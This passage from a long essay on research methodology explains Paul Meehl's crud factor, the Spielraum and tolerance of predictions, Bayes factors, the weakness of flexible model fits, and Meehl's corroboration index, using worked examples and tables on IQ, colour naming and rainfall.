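Meehl reached his one chance in three by applying the two-urn model to a field where the average correlation is 0.30. A researcher measures 74 people on one trait and splits them into a high half and a low half. On a bell curve, the high half averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean and the low half 0.80 below it, a gap of 1.6. A correlation of 0.30 means people who are one standard deviation higher on the first trait are, on average, 0.30 standard deviations higher on the second. So the two halves should differ on the second trait by 1.6 × 0.30 = 0.48 standard deviations.

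With 37 people in each half, the standard error of the difference is about 0.24, so the expected difference is about two standard errors. A one-sided 5% test requires a difference of 1.65 standard errors. Meehl calculates that the expected result exceeds this threshold by about 0.35 standard errors, so the actual result will fall below it by chance 36% of the time. The power is therefore 0.64. Halving it, because a coin flip determined the predicted direction, gives 0.32, or about one chance in three. With an average correlation of 0.40, the expected difference is 0.64 standard deviations, the power is 0.86 and the success rate is 0.43.

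Researchers predict direction better than a coin flip would, because they have the common sense that Meehl called the bubba factor. If common sense gave them the right direction 80% of the time, the two success rates would rise to 51% and 69%, with no contribution from the theory. Meehl thought that positive and negative correlations might be about equally common in measures of political, religious and social beliefs, but almost nowhere else. He had doubts even about those measures, because researchers choose which end of a scale to call high.

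Psychologists who played down the crud factor told Meehl that background correlations were tiny and reached significance only in gigantic samples. The table below lets us check this by repeating his calculation for weaker correlations and larger studies. It assumes that all the correlations in a field are equally strong and that a coin decides the predicted direction. (The 33% differs from Meehl's 32% only because of rounding.)

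| Background correlation | Worthless theory passes, 37 people per group | 400 per group | 4,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6% | 15% | 49% |
| 0.10 | 9% | 36% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.30 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.40 | 43% | 50% | 50% |

The psychologists were right about weak correlations in small studies. If the background correlation is 0.05 and there are 37 people per group, a worthless theory passes 6% of the time, so the usual 5% is a reasonable guide. With 400 per group it passes 15% of the time, and with 4,000 almost half the time. Groups of 37 were typical when Meehl wrote. Psychologists who now use surveys of many thousands of people have to worry about much smaller background correlations than he did.

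Meehl also denied that the correlations were tiny. The MMPI's clinical scales typically correlate with each other at 0.35 to 0.40, although some of them describe nearly opposite conditions. Correlations between the scales of a well-known vocational interest questionnaire average close to 0.40. These correlations are large, but they are between scales of the same questionnaire, and Meehl noted that tests with a similar format tend to correlate for that reason alone. They are a poor guide to how strongly a child's religious denomination correlates with a test of colour naming. He admitted that nobody, including him, had accurate information about the average correlation in any field.

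### What later studies found

For half a century, few researchers tried to estimate how much everything correlates with everything. Orben and Lakens say the crud factor was a niche topic that became important once psychologists had large data sets. According to Orben's *Travel Grant Report*, their paper maps how researchers have used the idea and offers a common definition. Researchers often use it to dismiss correlations that are statistically significant but very small. Orben and Lakens complain that it has become a convenient way to disregard unwanted results, when it should be a large inconvenience for the whole discipline. Someone who dismisses a rival's correlation of 0.08 as crud needs a reason not to dismiss their own correlation of 0.10.

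Ferguson and Heene (2021), in *Providing a Lower-Bound Estimate for Psychology's Crud Factor*, measured the background level of correlation in research on aggression. They used a large American survey that follows adolescents into adulthood, and correlated participants' self-reported delinquency with 15 variables that have little theoretical connection to aggression. They also correlated conduct problems with 14 "nonsensical" variables in a second survey, Understanding Society. Many of the correlations were significant, and some approached or exceeded 0.10. Ferguson and Heene recommend that researchers not count any correlation below 0.10 as support for a hypothesis.

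This is a sensible warning to anyone with a directional theory about aggression, but a correlation of 0.12 isn't reliable evidence either if some nonsensical variables correlate with aggression just as strongly. The rule also shouldn't apply to every theory. If a theory predicted a correlation very close to 0.05, a large study that found 0.05 would be good evidence for it.

Other researchers use different cutoffs. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* explains why some psychometricians (specialists in psychological measurement) regard correlations of 0.10 to 0.30 as inconsequential. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* reports 198 correlations between tasks from a battery designed to measure how people control their own thinking. The median was 0.13, which the article considers on a par with the crud factor, a disappointing result for anyone who hoped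 the tasks measured a common ability. But the article describes the crud factor as the idea that correlations between 0 and 0.20 are only noise, and Meehl meant almost the opposite. A real correlation of 0.13 has a cause, which may even be the one the researcher had in mind, but a correlation of that size gives little reason to think so.

Published results are an unreliable source for estimating background correlations. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* found that 95% of the non-significant correlations in its data lay between 0 and 0.21, ignoring the sign. On average they were larger than chance alone would produce. Background correlations could explain this, but so could studies that missed effects their theories had correctly predicted. The upper limit of 0.21 also depends on sample size. In a study of 90 people, chance alone often produces correlations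 of 0.1 or more when the true value is zero, and anything above 0.21 would be significant and so excluded.

A large health data set gives a lower figure. *An atlas of exposome–phenome associations in health and disease risk* reports correlations among many environmental exposures. The median absolute correlation was 0.05. Among correlations that passed a very strict significance test, it was 0.21, so estimating the background from significant results alone would give a figure about four times too high. With the sign included, the overall median was 0.01, so positive and negative correlations were almost equally common. Meehl's coin is therefore a fairly good model for these variables, although it is a bad one for tests of ability.

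So Meehl's 0.30 looks high for variables that do not come from the same questionnaire. Newer figures are closer to 0.05 or 0.10, although they come from only a few areas. With a correlation of 0.10, his one chance in three falls to about one in eleven for the studies he had in mind, but stays above one in three for a study with 400 people per group.

### Measuring the background in one field

A more basic objection is that the crud factor has no definite value until someone says which variables to include. The average correlation will be much higher among ability tests than among unrelated habits. Orben and Lakens leave open whether researchers can estimate the crud factor, or even prove that it exists. Nobody can prove that every correlation differs from zero, because a correlation that one study fails to detect may just be too small for that study to detect.

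This is a good objection to quoting one figure for the whole of psychology. But Meehl wrote of the average in "a given research domain", and researchers testing a particular theory can choose a suitable set of variables. They then need to estimate how large a correlation to expect if the theory is false and everything else about the people and the measurements stays the same.

The psychologist with the stained-glass theory could give the same children 40 other tests about which the theory makes no prediction, such as arithmetic, copying speed and memory for digits. The liturgical children were ahead by 0.2 standard deviations on colour naming. Suppose they were ahead by at least as much on 12 of the other tests. About a third of the 41 tests would then show such a lead, and the psychologist would have no reason to use stained glass to explain the one in colour naming. If they were ahead by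 that much on none of the others, the colour-naming result would be much harder to dismiss. The psychologist should choose the 40 tests before looking at the results and report all of them.

The method relies on the psychologist's judgement about which tests are irrelevant. If some of these supposedly irrelevant tests also required close attention to colour, the theory would predict a difference on them too, and the background would look larger than it is. Ferguson and Heene relied on the same kind of judgement when they chose their nonsensical variables.

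*The Crud Factor*, an interactive web page, turns the idea into a formula. Instead of asking whether the true correlation is zero, a researcher asks whether it could be a typical background correlation for the field. Let σ be the spread (standard deviation) of the true background correlations, *r* the observed correlation and *n* the number of people. The test statistic is

z = |atanh(*r*)| / √(σ² + 1/(*n* − 3)),

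where atanh is a transformation that hardly changes small correlations. The term 1/(*n* − 3) covers the luck of sampling, and σ² covers the background.

Suppose that σ is 0.10 and that a study of 1,000 people finds a correlation of 0.15. The usual test, which leaves out σ², gives z = 4.8 and a p-value of about two in a million. With σ² included, z is only 1.4 and the p-value is 0.15, so the correlation is unremarkable for its field. Even an unlimited sample would lower the p-value only to about 0.13. The sampling variance, 1/(*n* − 3), equals σ² when *n* is 1/σ² + 3, or 103 people here. Adding people beyond that mainly measures the background correlations more precisely.

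*Significance and Replication in simple counting experiments* (2020) proposes the same kind of test, which it calls a distributional null hypothesis. It argues that testing against an effect of exactly zero assumes perfect control of every confounding variable (an outside influence, such as social class, that can produce the predicted result) in every experiment. With a distributional null hypothesis, only effects above a certain size can be significant, however large the sample.

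*The Crud Factor* also gives the lowest possible error rate for someone who has only the correlation and must decide whether it reflects a direct cause or the background. If the direct cause adds a correlation as large as σ, the error rate is 31%, even with unlimited data. If it adds three times σ, the rate falls to 7%. The formula for z also assumes that background correlations are centred on zero. Among ability tests nearly all of them are positive, so an ordinary positive correlation would look more unusual than it is. For those tests, the researcher should measure the distance from the field's average correlation.

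Many researchers try to remove background correlations by statistical adjustment, for example by comparing only children whose parents have similar incomes. *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (2025) tested this on a simulated population with many yes-or-no features that all correlated with each other, though none caused any other. When an investigator recognised one, two, four or eight of these features as confounding variables and adjusted for them by regression, the standard method, the remaining features still produced an association between two variables that had no effect on each other. The population is artificial, since every pair of features has the same correlation, and real surveys involve more complicated causes, according to the article. But the difficulty is general, because researchers can adjust only for what they have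 measured.

### Does random assignment remove the problem?

If a treatment is assigned at random, as in the potash trial, the groups will differ in social class and every other trait only by chance, which the significance test allows for. *The Crud Factor* lists random assignment first among the ways around its limit. The psychologist can't assign children to denominations, but could put stained glass in some randomly chosen classrooms and plain glass in others. If the children with stained glass became better at naming colours, nobody could attribute the result to their parents' income.

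By 1990, Meehl had accepted this. He wrote that the crud factor does not apply to pure experiments, in which the researcher is not studying the traits people bring with them. In a footnote, he added that Lykken and several able graduate students thought him too conservative, and that they made a strong case but had not persuaded him. He did not give their reasons.

In 1967, when he still applied his argument to experiments, Meehl had been closer to Lykken's position, although he expected experimental effects to be smaller on average. For example, he knew of no interesting theory that connected hunger with colour naming. But he was confident that a large enough sample and a reliable test would show a difference between people who had not eaten for ten hours and people who had just had a full meal, because hunger raises arousal. Random assignment in such an experiment guarantees that any difference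 not due to chance comes from the missed meals, but the researcher may still be wrong about how they caused it.

The size of the study helps reconcile these two positions. Suppose the incidental effects of experimental treatments are about 0.05 standard deviations. With 100 people per group, a worthless theory would pass about 6% of the time, so Meehl's later view would be correct for practical purposes. With 10,000 per group, it would pass 49% of the time, and Lykken would be right to worry. A good control condition reduces the incidental effects further. If the plain windows are as new and as bright as the stained glass, the psychologist can rule out novelty and brightness as explanations.

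Many psychological experiments also combine a randomly assigned treatment with a trait that people already have, and Meehl counted these as correlational. In his example, a researcher tries to make randomly chosen students anxious by falsely telling them that they failed a mid-term exam, then looks at whether introverts and extraverts differ in how much they want company. The researcher can randomize who receives the bad news but not who is an introvert. Meehl pointed out that a top student may disbelieve the grade or be angry about it, while a weak student may be used to failing. If the introverts in the sample happen to be better students, they could react differently from the extraverts for reasons unrelated to introversion.

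## Setting the range of possible results and seeing how much a prediction rules out

The stained-glass theory is easy to confirm because it predicts only that the liturgical children will name more colours, and many other influences could put them ahead. If it predicted a lead of between 1.5 and 2.5 patches a minute, most other influences would produce a difference that was too small, too large or in the wrong direction. A successful prediction would then be harder to explain without the theory.

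To measure how much a prediction rules out, Meehl compared two ranges. The *Spielraum* is the range of results that seem possible before anyone consults the theory, and the *tolerance* is the part of that range that the theory allows. The smaller the tolerance is relative to the Spielraum, the more the prediction rules out.

### From von Kries to Meehl

Spielraum is an ordinary German word for leeway. Johannes von Kries, a physiologist, made it a technical term in an 1886 book on probability. He suspected that people in many fields assigned exact numbers to probabilities without a proper basis, and he wanted to know when such numbers were meaningful.

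A roulette wheel illustrates his answer. A tiny change in the strength of the spin moves the ball from red to black, so the range of possible spins divides into thin strips of nearly equal width that lead alternately to red and black. On a wheel with no zero, red has a probability of about one half because it takes up about half of that range. This probability is a fact about the wheel and doesn't depend on anyone's confidence or on a record of past spins. *Origins of the logical theory of probability* calls this interpretation highly original because it makes probability both logical and objectively physical.

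The same article traces von Kries's influence on Ludwig Wittgenstein and on Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in the 1920s and 1930s. Wittgenstein worked with logical possibilities instead of physical ones. "It is raining" and "it is windy" can each be true or false, which gives four combinations. "It is raining or windy" is true in three of them, while "it is raining and windy" is true in only one. The second statement rules out more combinations, so we learn more about the weather from it. "Either it is raining or it is not" is true in all four, so we learn nothing from it.

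Popper argued that the more a scientific theory forbids, the greater its content and the easier it is to refute. For example, if a theory of attitude change allows a persuasive message to win people over, put them off or leave them unmoved, then no response to the message can count against the theory.

Nalborczyk writes in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* that Meehl took the term *Spielraum* from the Vienna Circle. Meehl had a personal link to the Circle through Herbert Feigl, a former member with whom he helped found the Minnesota center. But the term's meaning had changed, since Wittgenstein used it for the possibilities a statement leaves open, which is closer to what Meehl called tolerance. Von Kries had also required a physical reason for treating equal stretches of a range as equally probable, like the thin strips on the roulette wheel, and psychologists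 seldom have such a reason.

### Where the limits come from

Nalborczyk says the limits of a Spielraum, the range of possible results, can come from the definition of a scale, from physical facts, or from background knowledge about the results such studies produce. For example, a questionnaire may be scored from 0 to 20, and a predicted human height would fall between the heights of the shortest and tallest people alive.

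These sources can give very different ranges for the same prediction. In the colour-naming test, a score can't fall below zero, by definition, and no child can speak fast enough to name more than, say, 150 patches a minute. The difference between the two groups' averages must therefore lie within 150 patches either way, a range of 300. Now suppose that, in school records, groups like these hardly ever differ by more than half a standard deviation on any test, which is five patches here. Background knowledge then cuts the range to 10 patches. A predicted lead of between 1.5 and 2.5 patches takes up 1/300 of the wide range and 1/10 of the narrow one. The narrow range is the better choice, because nobody expected a lead of 100 patches and the theory deserves no credit for ruling it out.

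Meehl pointed out that agronomists know roughly how much fertiliser a farmer could afford to use and what it might do. Nobody expects it to multiply the yield of wheat by five. He thought that researchers testing theories in soft psychology usually had no comparable "reasonable range", or a much less definite one. This is a serious difficulty for his proposal, because he meant it mainly for those researchers.

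Meehl's forecasts of April rain show how quickly added detail narrows a prediction. April's 30 days can be wet or dry in just over a billion patterns, and "rain some time in April" excludes only one of them, the completely dry month. If everyone already expects five wet days, those days can fall in 142,506 ways, and a theory that predicts the exact days allows only one. If a wet day can bring anything up to 20 millimetres, and the theory also predicts each amount to within a millimetre either way, each prediction allows a tenth of the range, so the five together allow one part in 100,000. Predicting both the days and the amounts leaves about one possibility in 14 billion.

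In real weather, these possibilities aren't equally likely, because wet days cluster and light rain is more common than heavy rain. Allowing for that would change the figures a lot, but the full forecast would still be far harder to get right by luck than "rain some time in April".

### What a success is worth

We can turn a range into a measure of support by calculating a likelihood ratio. Suppose a theory predicts one person's IQ, and the Spielraum, or range of possible results, is 55 to 145, three standard deviations on either side of the average. Nalborczyk's example is a predicted score between 111 and 114, which allows 3 of those 90 points, while a prediction of "above 100" allows 45.

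Assume for the moment that a true theory always passes its test and that, if the theory is false, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. A false theory that predicts 111 to 114 then passes one time in 30, so a success multiplies the odds on the theory by 30. One that predicts "above 100" passes half the time, so a success multiplies the odds by only 2. The last column of the table shows the effect of a success on a theory that started with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

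| Predicted IQ | Share of the range allowed | Success multiplies the odds by | Probability after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1/2 | 2 | 18% |
| 100 to 130 | 1/3 | 3 | 25% |
| 105 to 120 | 1/6 | 6 | 40% |
| 111 to 114 | 1/30 | 30 | 77% |

In Meehl's youth there were half a dozen major theories of animal learning and a few minor ones, and he considered all of them refuted. He could not believe that theories of personality or social behaviour had better prospects, so he started by putting their chance of being true, or very nearly true, at about one in ten at most. He then supposed that the evidence for such a theory had a likelihood ratio of 2, and calculated that the theory's probability would rise only to about 20% (more precisely 18%, as in the table), which means it would probably still be wrong despite its success.

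A researcher could try to make up for vague predictions by testing many of them. Five directional successes multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, slightly more than one success with the three-point interval. But this holds only if the five results would be independent of each other if the theory were false. If the liturgical children are ahead on five tests of attention to colour, their social class might account for all five leads, and the last four would then add very little evidence.

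Assuming that a true theory always passes gives narrow predictions too much credit. Suppose the person's true level is 112.5, exactly as the theory implies, but scores on the IQ test scatter around the true level with a standard deviation of 3 points. The observed score will fall between 111 and 114 only 38% of the time. A success then multiplies the odds by about 11, not 30, and the correct theory fails more often than it passes. Even predicting 112.5 to the nearest hundredth of a point would raise that multiplier only to about 12, because the test isn't precise enough to distinguish such close scores.

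A better test with a scatter of 1.5 points would help, because the correct theory would pass 68% of the time and a success would multiply the odds by about 20. This is the physics side of the contrast Meehl drew in 1967 between physics and psychology. The prediction "above 100" gains almost nothing from the better test, since a person whose true level is 112.5 would nearly always pass with either one.

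In the abstract for a talk in January 2003, Meehl advised psychologists to try to invent theories strong enough to predict a point or a narrow interval, not just that a difference lies "on one side of zero". He also wrote Bayes' formula on the blackboard. These calculations are based on that formula, which is a rule for updating probabilities.

### The price of vagueness in the Bayes factor

So far, every prediction has either passed or failed. Bayesians usually compare theories with the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the actual result under one theory divided by its probability under another. To calculate it, a researcher has to spread a total probability of one, for each theory, over all the results that theory allows, so the more results a theory allows, the less probability each one gets on average.

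*Appraising and Amending Theories* contrasts two predictions about a quantity that runs from −1 to 1, such as a correlation. A vague theory predicts a value above 0, and a precise theory predicts a value between 0.1 and 0.3. If we cut the range into 100 equal strips, the vague theory allows 50 of them and the precise theory allows 10. If we then spread the probability evenly over the allowed strips, each one gets 2% under the vague theory and 10% under the precise one. With no theory, each strip gets 1%.

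Suppose a very large study finds a correlation of almost exactly 0.2. Both theories predicted this successfully, but the result was 10 times as probable under the precise theory as with no theory, and only twice as probable under the vague one. The Bayes factor is therefore 5 in favour of the precise theory. A study of 100 people would measure the correlation less exactly, so the factor would be about 3.5.

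If the study found 0.4 instead, the precise theory would have failed and the vague one would win. The Bayes factor rewards precision only when the precise prediction comes true. (Meehl thought that a near miss by a precise theory also deserved some credit, and his corroboration index gives it some.)

A defender of the vague theory could object that nobody who predicts a positive correlation thinks 0.9 is as likely as 0.2. That is reasonable, and the defender may put most of the probability on small correlations instead of spreading it evenly, which will shrink the penalty. But this makes the prediction more definite, and a correlation of 0.9 would now count against it. The defender has to fix the spread before the result is known, because otherwise they could always put the probability where the result turned out to be.

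A score between 111 and 114 is also a score above 100, so the precise claim can never be more probable than the vague one, but it can still gain more support from the same result. Suppose that a theory predicts a score above 100 and has 15 versions, each predicting a different three-point band between 100 and 145. Each version has a probability of 1%, so the general theory has a probability of 15%. There is an 85% probability that the theory is false, in which case the score could fall anywhere in the range. If the person scores 112, that eliminates 14 of the versions, and the version that predicted 111 to 114 rises from 1% to 26%. The general theory also rises to 26%, because only this version of it is left, but it started at 15%, so it has gained much less.

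Popper insisted that a theory's probability is different from the support it has earned. A theory that rules out more is less probable at the outset, but scientists want such theories anyway. Nalborczyk notes that Popper chose the word "corroboration" because it was not already connected with probability theory. Bayesians can make his point without giving up probability, since they can distinguish how much the evidence has raised a theory's probability from how probable the theory is now.

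### Accounts that could have fitted anything

A prediction in psychology often becomes definite only after the researcher has seen the data. In psychoanalysis, for example, an interpretation of what a patient says or dreams might name a need, a defence that disguises it, and an object, which is the person or thing the need is directed at. An analyst who can choose from 20 needs, 20 defences and 40 objects has 20 × 20 × 40 = 16,000 possible interpretations. Each may sound very specific, such as anger at a brother disguised as concern for his health.

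Suppose each interpretation has a 1 in 100 chance of fitting a particular dream by luck. About 160 of the 16,000 will then fit, and an analyst who finds one of them has learned almost nothing about the patient. The analyst could then test the same interpretation on the next dream. By luck alone, one or two of the 16,000 would probably fit two dreams in a row, but there would be less than a 2% chance that any would fit three. So a fit to three dreams could be real evidence, provided that the analyst did not change the interpretation and that "fit" had a definite meaning. Analysts can rarely guarantee a definite meaning, and the same person's dreams on successive nights are hardly independent.

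Theories with equations can have the same weakness. Many contain *free parameters*, numbers the theory leaves open and the researcher adjusts until the equations match the data as closely as possible. For example, a theory of forgetting might specify the kind of curve along which memory fades, but not how fast it fades or the level at which it stops. The researcher then plots the adjusted curve through the observations and reports how closely it fits.

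Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argued that a match between a theory and data should not be treated as support on its own. A reader also needs to know how flexible the theory is, meaning which results it could not have fitted; how variable the data are, and whether they firmly exclude those results; and how likely other results were in the first place.

In the forgetting example, adjusting the two parameters might let the theory fit any steady decline, fast or slow. It could not fit memory that improved with time, but nobody expected people to remember more after a month than after a day. The theory therefore excludes half the directions a curve could take without excluding any result that was likely. If each person's score also varied so much that a straight line would fit the data equally well, the data wouldn't favour the theory's curve over the line.

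Roberts and Pashler recommend working out what a theory allows as its parameters vary, checking how firmly the data agree with those limits, and asking whether plausible alternative results would have violated them. This is close to Meehl's comparison of tolerance with Spielraum, but usefully extends it to theories whose tolerance can be hidden. Any reader can see Meehl's interval for an IQ score, whereas a researcher may have to simulate a theory with free parameters thousands of times to find its tolerance.

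Roberts and Pashler also looked for a theory that was supported mainly by good fits and later led to demonstrable progress, but there seemed to be none. This argument is weaker than the logical one because it depends on which theories they considered and what counts as progress. In *Thorstein Veblen and experimental psychology*, Roberts wrote that experimental psychologists had been supporting mathematical theories with good fits for more than 50 years. He and Pashler considered this what the physicist Richard Feynman called cargo-cult science, work that looks like science but isn't.

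Flexibility also harms the prediction of new data. A model with many free parameters can adjust to the accidents of one sample, such as two children having colds on the day of the test, and those accidents won't recur in the next sample. The model that fits the existing data best can therefore be the worst choice. Pitt and Myung, psychologists at Ohio State University, describe methods of model selection that account for differences in flexibility. These methods do better than goodness of fit alone because they assess how well a model will generalise to other data.

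*Arrested Theory Development* argues that the abundance of flexible theories explains psychology's problems with replication better than the usual diagnosis, which is that researchers fail to distinguish exploring data from testing hypotheses. Good theories, on this view, are hard to vary: they explain what they are meant to explain, and nobody can easily adapt them to explain the opposite. The stained-glass theory is easy to vary. If the liturgical children had named fewer colours, a psychologist could have proposed that vivid surroundings dull the attention, which would have seemed about as natural as the original theory.

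### Width and improbability

Would a theory that allows less of the range always gain more from a success? No, because width only stands in for what really matters, which is how improbable the result would be if the theory were false. Meehl himself put it in terms of probability when he set out the structure of a test in 1990. The predicted observation should have a small probability "absent theory". (He later linked this demand to a rule he called Salmon's principle.)

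The forecast "rain some time in April" excludes only one of about a billion possible patterns of wet and dry days, the one in which every day is dry. In Minnesota the forecast is worthless. But in a desert where any given day has one chance in 1,000 of rain, a dry April has a probability of 97%. The forecast would have only a 3% chance of coming true by luck there, and a success would multiply the odds on the theory by more than 30.

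Predicting only the direction of a result can be risky for the same reason, if that direction is surprising. In the earlier example of ability tests, 80% of the correlations were positive. Correctly predicting a positive correlation multiplies the theory's odds by at most 1.25, while correctly predicting a negative one multiplies them by up to 5, even though each prediction allows half the scale.

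A precise prediction can also carry no risk. Suppose a theory of intelligence predicts that a large representative sample will have an average IQ between 99 and 101. Test designers set the average at 100, so every rival theory predicts the same value. A success therefore doesn't favour any of them, even though the predicted range covers only 2 points out of 90 and, by width alone, a success should multiply the odds by 45.

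Even for a person about whom we know nothing, the assumption of an even spread is wrong, because IQ scores follow a bell curve. Three intervals of the same width show how much this matters:

| Predicted IQ | Factor if scores are evenly spread | Factor if scores follow the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 99 to 102 | 30 | 13 |
| 111 to 114 | 30 | 18 |
| 141 to 144 | 30 | nearly 700 |

The factor for 111 to 114 would fall further if we knew more about the person. If we already expected a score of about 112, give or take 5 points, from a school record, a false theory would have a 24% chance of passing, and a successful prediction would multiply the theory's odds by only about 4.

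Psychologists who study mathematical models have had much the same argument. Veksler, Myers and Gluck (2015) proposed judging how persuasive a fit is by the proportion of all possible data patterns that the model can predict, which is a measure of width. Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017) argued in *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit* that this measure is unreliable. The IQ table shows one way any such proportion can mislead. Two models might each cover 10% of the possible patterns, but one might cover the patterns that nearly always occur.

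When there are definite rival theories, a researcher may not need a Spielraum. In a passage quoted in *Heads I win, tails you lose*, Popper admired the eclipse test because Einstein's theory was incompatible with results that "everybody before Einstein would have expected". Astronomers in 1919 thought light might not bend at all, or might bend by about 0.87 seconds of arc, the value that follows from Newton's theory if gravity acts on light. Einstein's theory predicted 1.75. A measurement close to 1.75 would count against both alternatives, and nobody had to decide how far light could conceivably bend.

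Theories in soft psychology rarely have such convenient rivals. Meehl thought that a group of students or colleagues could usually come up with a dozen plausible alternative explanations of a finding in a morning's conversation. Most of these would also predict only a direction, so they don't give the probability of any particular value. A researcher then has to compare the prediction with something like the Spielraum, because nothing better is available.

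### Who chooses the range?

A researcher can make a prediction look riskier by widening the Spielraum, the range of possible results. Suppose the theory that predicts a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 starts with a probability of 10% and its prediction succeeds. On the full scale from −1 to 1, the prediction covers a tenth of the range, and the success raises the theory's probability to 53%. If background knowledge limits correlations in the field to between −0.4 and 0.4, the prediction covers a quarter of the range and the probability rises to 31%. If nearly all correlations in the field lie between 0 and 0.4, as they might for a set of loosely related abilities, the prediction covers half the range and the probability rises to only 18%, no more than it would after a successful directional prediction on the full scale. The theory, prediction and result are the same in all three cases, and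 only the range differs.

The choice of range can also change which of two predictions looks riskier. One theory might predict a value above 0.3 and another a value between −0.1 and 0.1. On the full scale from −1 to 1, the first prediction allows 35% of the range and the second 10%, so the second seems much riskier. On a range from −0.4 to 0.4, the first allows 12.5% and the second 25%, so the first seems riskier, because the upper limit excludes most of the values above 0.3. Someone who compares theories by how much they exclude could therefore determine which theory does better by choosing the limits.

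Von Kries doubted exact probabilities in fields where nobody could justify the range or the way of dividing it, so he would probably have distrusted a psychologist who multiplies the odds by 30 based on a range chosen by eye. But researchers can't avoid this judgement by ignoring the range. A researcher who treats a significant difference in the right direction as strong support is also assuming something about how often false theories would succeed, and that assumption is usually a bad one.

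A researcher can limit the damage by choosing the range before seeing the result, giving reasons for it, and reporting how the conclusion changes with other reasonable limits. If a theory looks well supported on every range that its critics would accept, disagreement about the limits doesn't affect the conclusion. *Appraising and Amending Theories* suggests that a *multiverse analysis*, in which a researcher repeats an analysis in every defensible way, could be a first step towards a plausible range. It would show how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices. But all the versions use the same data, so the range might be too narrow, and it would be centred on the result that the theory is supposed to have predicted.

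A better method is to measure how often other comparisons produce the predicted result. The psychologist in the previous section gave the same children 40 tests that had nothing to do with stained glass. The predicted lead of 1.5 to 2.5 patches equals 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations. If the liturgical children have a lead of that size on 10 of the 40 tests, a false theory would have about a 25% chance of success, and the colour-naming result multiplies the odds by about 4. If they have such a lead on only 4 tests, the multiplier is about 10. With this method, the psychologist doesn't have to decide where the range of possible results ends or assume that every part of it is equally likely.

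If none of the 40 tests shows such a lead, the psychologist still can't conclude that it never happens by accident. Even if the true rate were 7%, 40 independent tests would show no such lead about one time in 20. Using 7% as a cautious estimate, a success multiplies the odds by about 14. Tests taken by the same children are not fully independent, so even 14 may be too high.

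## Scoring how close a prediction came

Suppose a theory predicts that someone's IQ will be between 111 and 114, and the person scores 120. If we only count passes and failures, this theory fails, while a rival that predicted "above 100" passes. That seems unfair, because the first prediction was much riskier and missed by only six points. If no theory is exactly true, as Meehl suspected, even a very good one will often miss slightly, so he wanted a score that gave credit for near misses. In *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, Nalborczyk quotes him replacing the question "Did I pass the test, which was stiff?" with "How close did I come?"

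### The corroboration index

When scientists call a prediction "remarkably precise", Meehl wrote in 1992, they are usually combining two judgements. One is how narrow the predicted interval was compared with what seemed possible beforehand, and the other is how close the result came. His *corroboration index* multiplies the two:

index = (1 − D/S) × (1 − I/S).

S is the width of the Spielraum, and I is the tolerance. D is the distance from the result to the nearest edge of the interval the theory allows, or zero if the result falls inside it. Meehl called the first factor *closeness* and the second *intolerance*. A theory that predicts a single value and gets it exactly right scores 1.

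For the IQ example, Meehl took a Spielraum of 55 to 145, so S is 90. The prediction "111 to 114" allows 3 points, which gives an intolerance of 1 − 3/90 = 0.97. A result of 120 is 6 points above the interval, so the closeness is 1 − 6/90 = 0.93, and the index is 0.90.

| Predicted IQ | Result | Closeness | Intolerance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 to 114 | 112 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 111 to 114 | 120 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
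| 111 to 114 | 70 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Above 100 | 120 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Above 100 | 70 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

With a result of 120, the sharp theory's incorrect prediction scores 0.90, higher than the 0.50 for the vague theory's correct one. Meehl intended this, and he thought scientists already give more credit to a theory that allows very little and just misses than to one that allows a lot and succeeds.

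Meehl summarised a theory's track record by averaging the index over all the studies that had tested it. One study with a score of 0.97 gives the same average as twenty such studies, so he also reported the number of studies and sometimes how much their scores varied. He left open whether to count only results that at least two laboratories had obtained.

### Why Meehl divides the error by the range

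Researchers normally judge a miss by comparing it with the standard error. Suppose a theory predicts a correlation of exactly 0.20 and a study finds 0.25. With 100 people, the miss is about half a standard error, so nobody would worry about it. With 10,000 people, it is more than five standard errors, and a significance test would firmly reject the prediction. But the theory is no further from the truth in the second study. The standard error helps a researcher decide whether a miss could be due to chance, but not whether it is large. In both studies, the miss is 2.5% of the full range of correlations, from −1 to 1.

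Meehl thought an engineer's percentage error was somewhat more helpful than the standard error, but percentage error depends on where the scale's zero is. If a theory predicts a temperature of 20°C and the thermometer shows 22°C, the error is 10%. In kelvins, which start from absolute zero, the same error is 0.7%. Dividing the error by the range of temperatures that seemed possible gives the same result on both scales.

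*Appraising and Amending Theories* illustrates the point with an error of 1,000 miles, which would be terrible for the distance between two cities but superb for the distance from the sun to Alpha Centauri. Nalborczyk adds that dividing the error by the Spielraum is one way to quantify Serlin and Lapsley's advice to decide how close is close enough.

The index depends on the choice of range, like every other measure based on a Spielraum. Doubling the IQ range to run from 10 to 190 would raise the sharp theory's score for a result of 70 from 0.53 to 0.76.

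### How well a bad guess scores

That 0.53 is suspicious. The theory predicted that the person would be comfortably above average, but the person was in the bottom 3% of the population. Yet the theory scores slightly higher than a correct prediction of "above 100".

Suppose the theory is worthless, so that the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 55 and 145. The result will miss the predicted interval by about 23 points on average, which is a quarter of the range. The average closeness is therefore about 0.75, and the average index is 0.72. Closeness is near zero only if the theory predicts one end of the range and the result falls at the other.

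The problem is worse with real IQ scores, because most people are near the middle. The prediction "111 to 114", applied to people chosen at random, would average about 0.81. It would score below 0.50 only for people with an IQ under about 68, who make up 1.5% of the population. A "theory" that predicted exactly 100 for everyone would average 0.87 without using any information about the people tested. Averaging over more studies wouldn't help us detect these guesses, because their average scores would only get closer to 0.81 and 0.87.

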